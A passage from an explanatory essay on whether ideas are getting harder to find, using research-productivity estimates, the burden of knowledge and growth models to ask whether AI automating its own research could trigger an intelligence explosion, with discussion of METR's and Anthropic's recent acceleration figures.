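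These cases might be unusual, so the researchers also studied publicly traded American companies. Among 469 firms that they could follow for three decades, research effort rose nearly fourfold, while sales growth per unit of effort fell ninefold. They had left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, which could bias the result. When they included those decades and treated growth below 1% as 1%, the fall was still eightfold. Sales are also a rough measure of discovery, since advertising or a rival's bankruptcy can raise them.

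For the American economy as a whole, they used *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while productivity growth fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. The table gives their 2017 estimates of β, assuming λ is 1. The ranges for crops reflect narrower and broader definitions of relevant research, and the range for firms reflects four measures of growth.

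| What grew | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | r with L fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | −3.5 to −6.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | −2.7 to −5.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 1.9 to −1.5 |
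| Listed firms | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.1 to −0.8 |

Forethought gives 3.1 as Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy and mentions a revision to 2.4. Jones rounds the 3.1 to 3. One of the two estimates for cotton puts r at 1.9, which in theory is enough for a finite-time singularity. That estimate comes from a period in which research effort rose only 1.7-fold, so it is better read as a sign of how noisy the method can be than as a forecast for cotton.

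Chips have the smallest positive β in the table even though their research productivity fell quickly. It fell quickly because companies greatly increased their research effort to meet the demand for better computers. Using this β, we can estimate that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors per chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-millionfold. Its growth would have slowed from 35% to 9% a year, which is still fast by most standards.

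Like r, β depends on the scale of measurement. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the tenth root of its transistor count, the same history gives a β of 2 instead of 0.2, but growth still fades.

### Too many researchers at once?

Another possible explanation for steady growth despite rising research effort is that discovery may be no harder than it used to be, but extra researchers may add little because they duplicate each other's work. If so, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going, since duplication won't increase, whereas growth will fade if the obstacle is accumulated knowledge.

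Data on steady growth cannot separate the two explanations. The growth rate of knowledge, δ·L^λ·A^(−β), stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of knowledge. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this relation to estimate the return to research, λ/β, from the ratio of the two growth rates. If research effort grows three times as fast as knowledge, we learn only that β is three times λ.

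Each of the first three rows below fits a history in which research effort grew by 6% a year and knowledge by 2%. The columns show what happens once research effort stops growing.

| λ | β | Stock doubles (year) | Quadruples (year) | Growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 117 | 1,050 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 61 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 39 | 86 | 1.25% |
| logarithmic | 0 | 35 | 69 | 2% |

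The last row uses a variant that Forethought mentions, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers and doesn't depend on existing knowledge. An increase from 100,000 researchers to 2.3 million would raise the growth rate by only 27%, which would be hard to find in the historical record. A fixed number of researchers would sustain exponential growth forever, as in Romer's model.

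Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 1, though they say there is no consensus on its value. They argue that their measure already allows for less talented recruits, and that duplication should matter less when the research force grows gradually than when it suddenly doubles. Evidence from individual firms suggests a lower value. Fort and colleagues found that a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more in the 2010s. But a single firm may be a poor guide to the whole world, since its discoveries also help other firms.

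Overcrowding can't fully explain the slowdown, because American productivity growth fell by nearly half while research effort rose 23-fold. If discovery were not getting harder (β = 0), adding researchers might achieve very little, but it should not make growth slower. Either discovery became harder or something outside research slowed productivity growth.

If growth has been steady and research effort then stops rising, the time growth takes to halve is 1 divided by the product of λ and the earlier growth rate of research effort. This time does not depend on the units used to measure knowledge. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year, so growth would halve in about 23 years if λ is 1 and in about 47 years if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.1, halving would take more than two centuries, which for practical purposes is close to Romer's result.

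### The burden of knowledge

There is also more direct evidence that accumulated knowledge slows researchers down. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) argued in 2009 that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new, which he called the *burden of knowledge*. Bloom and colleagues summarise his evidence that inventors are getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams.

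For example, suppose everyone starts training at 20 and retires at 65. Five years of training leave 40 years for research, while 15 years leave 30. The longer training cuts a lifetime's research by a quarter, even if researchers' ability and yearly productivity stay the same.

Researchers can limit the time they spend learning by choosing a narrower field and working with people who know the neighbouring ones. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported in 2007 that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in the 1950s and 3.5 by 2000. But specialists have to spend time explaining things to each other, and they may never hear of a useful idea from a distant field. Larger teams also make counts of papers misleading, since a paper with four authors may have taken four times as much work as a single-author paper.

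The burden of learning need not grow as fast as the stock of knowledge, because students don't have to read every earlier paper. Newton and Leibniz needed years to develop calculus, and students now learn the basics in a few months from a textbook that leaves out the dead ends. A general theory can also replace many separate facts. Better explanations are part of A, so growth in A offsets some of the burden it adds. The rising age of inventors suggests that these explanations have not kept up with the growing burden, though other causes, such as longer compulsory education, may have contributed.

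Longer education makes people better researchers, but Jones finds that it can't replace growth in the number of researchers for long. If each year of education raises a person's output by 5%, 20 years raise it about 2.7-fold, and the gain stops once every researcher has 20 years of education. For ability to keep growing exponentially, people whose parents had twice as much skill would have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and Jones says there is essentially no evidence for this.

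He estimates that education accounts for about a quarter of recent American growth. Population growth contributed only about a fifth of growth since 1950, and most of the rest came from a rising share of people working in research and from better use of people's talents. None of these sources is available when the number and ability of researchers stay fixed. The last two would eventually run out anyway, because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100% and there is a limit to how well talent can be used.

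### Papers, concepts and productivity

Whether knowledge seems to grow exponentially depends partly on how people count it. Jones compared three databases of academic publications and found that the annual number of papers grew by 3.3% to 4.4% a year between 1970 and 2020, a rate that doubles it every 16 to 21 years.

Much of this growth comes from having more authors. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière (2016) examined the early careers of researchers across more than a century and found no increase in papers per person after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors. If that held for a fixed research force, the number of papers per year would stay constant and the total would grow linearly, with r at 0.

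A paper is also a poor unit of knowledge, since one may contain a new theory and another a minor correction. Staša Milojević (2015) counted the distinct phrases in equally large samples of paper titles from physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The range of concepts grew roughly linearly while the number of papers grew exponentially. This method can understate the importance of a deep result that changes a field without introducing many new phrases.

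Thomas Philippon found a similar pattern in economic data. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he argued that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. On this view, new ideas add to the stock of knowledge rather than multiply it. The yearly gain occasionally jumps to a higher level, as it did in the United States in the 1930s, and stays there for decades.

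Some measures of health also grow linearly. Bloom and colleagues note that the highest female life expectancy of any country has risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840, so they measured medical progress in years of life saved, not as a percentage.

Linear growth means that r is 0 only if the number of researchers stayed the same. If that number rose while the yearly gain stayed constant, each researcher was adding less. A fixed number of researchers would then produce smaller gains every year, and r would be below 0.

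Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark, since ideas might look harder to find only because each one is small relative to a larger stock. Measuring absolute gains instead helps answer this objection. American total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the early 2000s while its percentage growth fell by nearly half, so the absolute gain per year was about 1.7 times as large at the end. Research effort was 23 times as large, so the absolute gain per unit of effort still fell more than tenfold.

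The objection has more force for chips. Each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than a researcher in 1971 did, but contributed less to the percentage growth rate. Existing knowledge therefore helped a great deal, but not quite enough to keep growth exponential with a fixed research force.

A popular claim has human knowledge growing much faster, doubling every 12 hours. The claim seems to come from a curve in the inventor Buckminster Fuller's *Critical Path* (1981) and from a 2006 IBM paper, which predicted that the world's information would soon double every 11 hours. IBM's forecast was about stored data, which includes copies of existing material as well as new knowledge. Even stored data could not double every 12 hours for a year, because it would grow by a factor of about 10^220, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

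### Are papers less disruptive?

If researchers are finding fewer important ideas, their citations might show it. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) measured how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it made the earlier work unnecessary. It scores low if they cite both. Average scores for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

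Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that most of the decline comes from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score, because later authors can't cite references that the database doesn't contain. Such gaps are more common in older records, so early papers look more disruptive than they were. Park and colleagues answered that the decline remains when they allow for missing references. Reference lists have also grown longer, which tends to lower scores because later authors are more likely to cite at least one item on the list.

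The original study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year had stayed roughly constant. If that is right, important breakthroughs did not become rarer overall, but it took many more researchers to produce the same number, which would fit a positive β. Still, disruption is different from usefulness, and a paper that confirms a theory and makes it more accurate can add a lot to A even if its disruption score is low.

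### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies of confidential US Census Bureau data dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured growth and inferred the production of ideas from it, so anything else that slows growth would look like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues therefore examined separately how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

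Their data cover all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose, even when they counted only breakthrough patents or weighted patents by how often other firms cited them. In the data on stock-market-listed firms that Bloom and colleagues used, the unweighted number of patents per dollar fell, but those firms' share of patents also fell, from 63% to 55%.

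Fort and colleagues also found that firms whose patent stocks grew faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link had not weakened. Other influences on this growth became less favourable, especially after 2002. They suggest that one of these may be that firms benefit less from each other's ideas. Changes in regulation or competition could also reduce growth without making discovery harder.

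The results weaken the case for a β as high as 3, but they do not show that a fixed research force could sustain exponential growth. The link is between percentages. A firm with 100 patents that gains ten a year increases its stock by 10%. If the same researchers keep gaining ten a year, the increase will be only 5% once the firm has 200 patents. To keep the percentage constant, they would have to double their yearly output each time the stock doubled. Patents also cover only some of firms' ideas.

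Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that a firm's return on an extra dollar of accumulated research had doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why managers have not complained or cut their research budgets, if research productivity in private firms has really been falling by 8% to 10% a year.

Their explanation is that research has become more effective, but its results become obsolete sooner because rivals' research has improved too. For example, VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for personal computers introduced in 1979, soon had more than 18 competitors. Lotus replaced it as market leader in 1983 with a better design.

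High returns to firms can therefore coexist with slow growth in the economy as a whole. If a new product earns a company $10 million a year and $8 million of that comes from customers who leave a rival, the economy gains much less than the company does. Managers would still have good reason to spend more on research, if only to keep their own customers. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established firms do more research to protect their market position. In that case, a count of researchers overstates the effort going into discovery, and β is lower than it appears.

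A similar problem arises if research has drawn in less suitable people. In recent work cited by Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu attribute falling research productivity to workers moving from production into innovation, and they expect the fall to be temporary. It would end when the number of researchers stopped growing, so a fixed research force would do better than past trends suggest. Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if pay closely follows ability.

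### New fields and better instruments

Returns to research could diminish in every field yet stay constant overall if new fields keep opening, as electricity and semiconductors did after steam engines reached their limits. Bloom and colleagues respond that if all growth came from new kinds of product, research productivity for the whole economy should have stayed constant, but it fell 41-fold. They also considered the possibility that the number of products rises with the number of researchers, so that the effort spent on each product stays the same. Research productivity should then have been constant within single fields such as chips or corn, but they found that it was not.

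They acknowledge one gap in this argument. Research aimed at opening new fields might be as productive as ever but make up a small, constant part of the total, with all the extra effort going into improving existing products. They think this is unlikely because they know of no model that explains why that part would stay constant in a growing economy.

New fields can also have a period of increasing returns. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before its long decline, perhaps because early discoveries gave researchers reusable methods. During such a period r may exceed 1 within the field. New fields would have to open much more often than they have so far, or be much larger, to raise a whole civilisation's growth rate tenfold and keep it there. With a fixed number of researchers, some would also have to leave old fields to work in the new ones.

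Better instruments could also sustain the pace of discovery, but only if they help more than past ones did, relative to the difficulty of the remaining problems. Instruments are part of A, so estimates of β already include their help. A modern sequencing machine reads more DNA in a day than a 1980s laboratory could in years. Yet between 1970 and 2015, as researchers gained cheap sequencing, personal computers and the internet, their measured productivity fell.

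A richer society can also buy more equipment for the same number of researchers, as Weitzman's society pays for more testing out of its growing output. In the simplest model of this kind, spending a constant share of output on research is enough for exponential growth with a constant population. Bloom and colleagues designed their measure to test this case as well. It divides research spending by wages, which rise along with output, so a constant share would give a constant number of researchers. They found that this number rose 23-fold, so Americans devoted a growing amount of effort to research without getting faster growth.

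Fort and colleagues cite recent papers arguing that researchers and equipment are most productive together, so a shortage of equipment can make ideas look harder to find. If so, a fixed number of researchers with much more equipment might do better than the estimates suggest. Eventually the researchers' time would become the constraint, because somebody still has to choose the questions and interpret the results. A machine that could do both would count as a researcher, so L would no longer be fixed.

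## What changes when knowledge is used to build better minds?

A better microscope helps biologists make discoveries, but it does not create more biologists. Most knowledge likewise makes further discovery easier or harder without changing the number or ability of researchers. But some knowledge raises discovery capacity (L) directly. If programmers find a way to run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, the extra researchers can look for the next improvement, which may increase their number again.

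Weaker kinds of feedback have existed for a long time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips. But engineers still had to use the tools, and better chips did not increase the number of engineers. In Kremer's model, better technology did increase the number of people, by feeding more of them, but they took years to grow up. AI systems that can do research could make the feedback much faster by developing better AI systems themselves, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on this step.

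### Adding the researchers to the equation

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power, C. If A is the efficiency of the software, or how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power, the amount of AI labour is

L = C·A

Twice as many chips would double the labour, and so would software that needed half as much computation for the same work. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

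dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, this has the form dA/dt = k·A^r, with

r = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed research force, r was 1 − β, so an explosion required β to be negative. Now it only requires λ to be greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

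In the table, software efficiency starts out tripling every year. The research force is fixed in the first column, and the software does the research in the other two.

| | Fixed research force, β = 0.4 | AI labour, λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 | AI labour, λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ten times as efficient | 3.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 12 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 years |
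| 1,000 times | 34 years | 13.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Growth per year at that point | 7% | 32% | 79-fold |
| Infinity | never | never | 4.6 years |

In the last column, the growth rate has risen tenfold after 4.1 years, when the software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. That would be enough for a singularity-like transition if a civilisation's other capabilities kept pace with its software, but they might not.

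It is hard to say which column is closest to reality. An explosion is impossible if β is about 3, as estimated for the whole American economy, because λ is at most 1. If β is 0.2, as estimated for computer chips, an explosion would be possible even with heavy duplication of effort.

Some papers define r differently. In Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's work for Forethought, for example, r is the ratio λ/β. When β is positive, both versions of r are above 1 in the same cases, but their values are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the ratio is 3 and the growth exponent is 1.2. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the ratio is still 3 but the exponent is 1.6. If growth starts at a rate of tripling per year, the equation reaches infinity after 4.6 years in the first case and 1.5 years in the second.

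### More researchers or better ones?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord regards this kind of labour explosion, which adds researchers without making them more capable, as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their labour to become more intelligent. The fastest route would presumably combine the two.

However, more labour may be a poor substitute for ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and calls this implausible. The paper separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do.

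Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks that take equally long and must all be finished, and AI can do 80 of them. Greater efficiency speeds up those 80, but even if they took no time, people would still need a fifth of the original time for the other 20. The project could therefore go at most five times as fast until AI could do an 81st task. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls tasks that hold back the whole project weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of these tasks.

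We can roughly estimate how much a gain in ability is worth for tasks that a weaker system can do with enough computing power. Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. They infer that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more AI researchers, based on a 2023 study of the trade-off between training a model for longer and letting it compute for longer when it answers. They warn that the figure is out of date and combines estimates from different tasks.

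### How long does each round take?

Improvement is continuous in the equation, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. They have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, by analogy with epidemics. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better training process, to decades for a new chipmaking technology.

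Explosive growth behaves very differently when it happens in steps rather than continuously. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at time 1. If A² is instead added once per step, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any finite number of steps. A stepwise process can reach infinity by a definite date only if it goes through infinitely many steps before then, so the steps have to keep getting shorter.

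The steps also have to shorten fast enough. If the first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand steps take about seven and a half years and a million take about 14. The total has no upper limit, so the steps are never all complete. If each step instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord proves that growth in steps has a finite-time singularity only if the step times add up to a finite total and the growing quantity, A, eventually passes every finite level.

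Tiny improvements can produce a singularity if the steps shorten fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, and a singularity occurs after about 100 units. In another, each step multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth step takes 1/n units of time, and there is no singularity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process in which each step is shorter than the last. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and the researchers who design the computers are programs running on them, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But building a chip or training a model always takes some time. If no doubling can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. Growth is then exponential again, but 24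 times as fast as at the start. A singularity-like transition can therefore happen without a mathematical singularity. Ord considers a path like this quite plausible, with growth speeding up until the steps cannot get shorter, continuing at that pace for a while, and then levelling off as the systems approach some limit.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, r would seem to be above 1. Yet if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never reach infinity. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, and suggests that developers report their generation times.

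### Feedback through chips and the economy

So far C has been fixed, but AI could also help design better chips, and companies could use the profits from AI to buy more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors at once. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth is explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

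Two sectors can explode together even if neither could alone. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of either software or hardware multiplies its own yearly gains by 2^0.6 and the other's by 2^0.5. With hardware fixed, software has an r of 0.6 and its growth fades. But doubling both multiplies the yearly gains in each by 2^1.1, or about 2.14, so both growth rates increase. If the 0.5 were 0.3, doubling both would multiply the gains by only 2^0.9, or about 1.87, and growth would fade in both.

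In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years. They assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulation therefore shows what could follow full automation of software research, but not when that automation will happen. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

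Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself, once AI can do the research. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Chip production has the highest estimate but depends least on new knowledge, since a second factory can make the same chips as the first. It is also likely to be slow, because people or robots have to build the factory.

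### How strong is the feedback now?

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that gives its developers some help to AI that builds its successors alone. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

One calculation of whether AI can speed up its own improvement combines three estimates. Software efficiency and the effort that goes into AI research have both roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The third and least certain estimate is how much each extra point adds to research effort. If it is 15%, then 0.065 points add about 1% to effort, just enough to produce the next 1% increase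 in efficiency. Above 15%, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, and Claude gave them no help at the start, the gain is only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger. In a research note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI, two of them write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

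Feedback below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. Suppose a company hires enough people and buys enough chips to raise its research effort by 1%. At 9% per point, the resulting better software adds another 0.6% to effort, which leads to a further 0.36%, and so on, for a total increase of about 2.5%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the reproduction number of a disease. If each infected person infects 0.6 others, every outbreak ends by itself but still infects more people than those who brought the disease in. If the number is above 1, the outbreak keeps growing. AI research could pass this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also progress very rapidly without passing it.

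This affects how we should read the best evidence of an acceleration so far, which METR published in November 2026 after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

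The increase in research speed may be larger than these figures suggest. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase, so research must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. We can check part of this. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, their product grows 13.5-fold. For benchmark scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, the product would have to grow about 140-fold a year. If compute keeps growing as before, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year, which is roughly three times its old growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

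Even a tripling in the rate of progress doesn't prove that the feedback sustains itself. Feedback with two thirds of the strength needed to do so would eventually triple the rate and keep it there, as long as the numbers of people and chips kept growing. If they stopped growing, progress would slow down.

The latest figures from Anthropic's staff are much higher, but they are self-reported in informal polls and interviews. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. If that doubling were real and applied to research effort as a whole, it would exceed the 15% threshold unless the newer model scored at least five points more on the Epoch index. But people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In an early 2025 METR experiment,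 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Saving staff time also does not speed up experiments that are waiting for computers.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index shows that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The 26% share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude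 did that share instantly and contributed nothing to the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers now find the models much more useful. It may also mean that research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, and if gains in software efficiency have not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026.

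Several things could end an acceleration early. AI may help with only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, reducing one's use to zero would only double the overall efficiency. Some improvements may also be useful only in larger models. In that case, software progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips, however many AI researchers they had.

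The gains may also be limited to tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. METR's finding concerns tasks that are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow abilities than in all the abilities that matter to the economy. They add that a narrow system might still discover something with much wider effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

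### A few insights or many pieces of content?

The economic models do not specify what makes a mind more capable. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected large returns from a few insights into how minds work. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, but humans have built cities and travelled to the Moon. If evolution achieved so much with modest changes, an AI that understood its own design might find more of them, and each would help it find the next. One project could then overtake the rest of the world before others could copy it.

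Hanson thought that a mind's abilities come mostly from its content, meaning a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, so no single insight would make a large difference. Many groups would each develop some of the pieces and buy or copy the others. AI would therefore improve the way the rest of the economy does, without one project getting far ahead. Like Pope, he attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to humans' ability to pass on what they learn.

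Hanson and Yudkowsky could both learn from the work of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko could rewrite its own rules of thumb, and it helped him win a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. But it soon stopped finding ways to improve itself. Lenat decided that programs like it lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday facts into a computer by hand. Hanson admired Cyc for taking content seriously, while Yudkowsky saw little intelligence in a list of hand-written facts.

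Language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Cyc did not lead to general intelligence, and the most capable systems use a fairly simple design that works for text, images and even proteins, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But that design is useless until developers train it on trillions of words, most of which people wrote. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most progress usually credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Several companies' models have also stayed close in ability, which fits Hanson's account better.

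Even if Hanson is right about content, an explosion could still happen. AI systems might produce the pieces themselves, and twice as many systems could produce them almost twice as fast, with less duplication than if they were all searching for the same insight. λ would then be close to 1. His view is mainly evidence against a sudden leap by a single project.

### Does science already show how self-improvement behaves?

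In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argued that no mind improves itself alone. A person's achievements depend on education, tools and other people, and someone with a modern brain who grew up outside any human culture would achieve very little. Likewise, no individual could design an AI that surpasses humans, and even attempting it takes a whole civilisation. A machine slightly more intelligent than one person would therefore still be much less capable than the civilisation that built it.

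This objection is strong against the idea of a machine that rewrites itself in isolation, but weaker against a company that can run many copies of a machine with access to everything people have written. According to Mint, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. These agents need not surpass civilisation to speed up research, because they can build on what people already know.

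Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide tools and methods for making more discoveries. Yet he judged that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to meet the same obstacles, such as harder problems and the growing effort needed for specialists to communicate with each other.

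The comparison leaves out how an intelligence explosion differs from ordinary discovery. More efficient software produces more AI labour, but scientific discoveries do not produce scientists in proportion to their value. Chollet's evidence also depends on how people rate the importance of discoveries. If their ratings are logarithmic, like chess ratings, they could rise steadily while A grows exponentially, and we cannot use them to determine whether λ is greater than β.

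Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis partly overlaps with Chollet's. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress in one component leaves others as bottlenecks, and that machines eventually run into physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. The philosopher David Chalmers had assumed that a given increase in intelligence would bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that diminishing returns make this doubtful, and that the extraordinary claim of growth by orders of magnitude needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

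An explosion is possible even with diminishing returns, which β measures, whenever λ exceeds β. In one of Thorstad's own examples, the number of transistors on a computer chip rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and their number had risen even a thousandth as much as the number of transistors, it would have risen about 3,000-fold, far more than the 18-fold increase needed. Chipmakers would still have needed factories and money, so Thorstad's point about bottlenecks stands.

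His demand for evidence is harder to answer. METR's findings cover one company over about a year and show a roughly twofold acceleration, whereas the hypothesis he disputes requires growth by orders of magnitude. By 2026, software improvements had already cut the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But people did most of the research behind that reduction, using rapidly growing numbers of chips, and nobody knows how much further it can go.

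## Could AI systems cause a transition by storing and sharing knowledge without becoming smarter?

AI systems could change the economy enormously without designing smarter successors. They could make discoveries, record them and pass them to one another. People have done this since the invention of writing, but AI systems could do it faster and in much larger numbers. This would count as knowledge alone in the wide sense, which allows for more minds or faster ones, but not smarter ones.

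### The knowledge production loop

Cotton-Barratt calls this process a *knowledge production loop*. A system uses what it knows to choose something to think about or try, then works on it and stores what it learns. It starts the next problem with more knowledge, which helps it produce better knowledge. The loop needs computing power, but the system's basic way of reasoning stays the same.

His example is DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors. The original AlphaGo learned from about 30 million positions in human games of Go, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, started with only the rules. Like AlphaGo, it used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to choose among them. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network suggested better moves for the search in the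 next games, and the cycle repeated.

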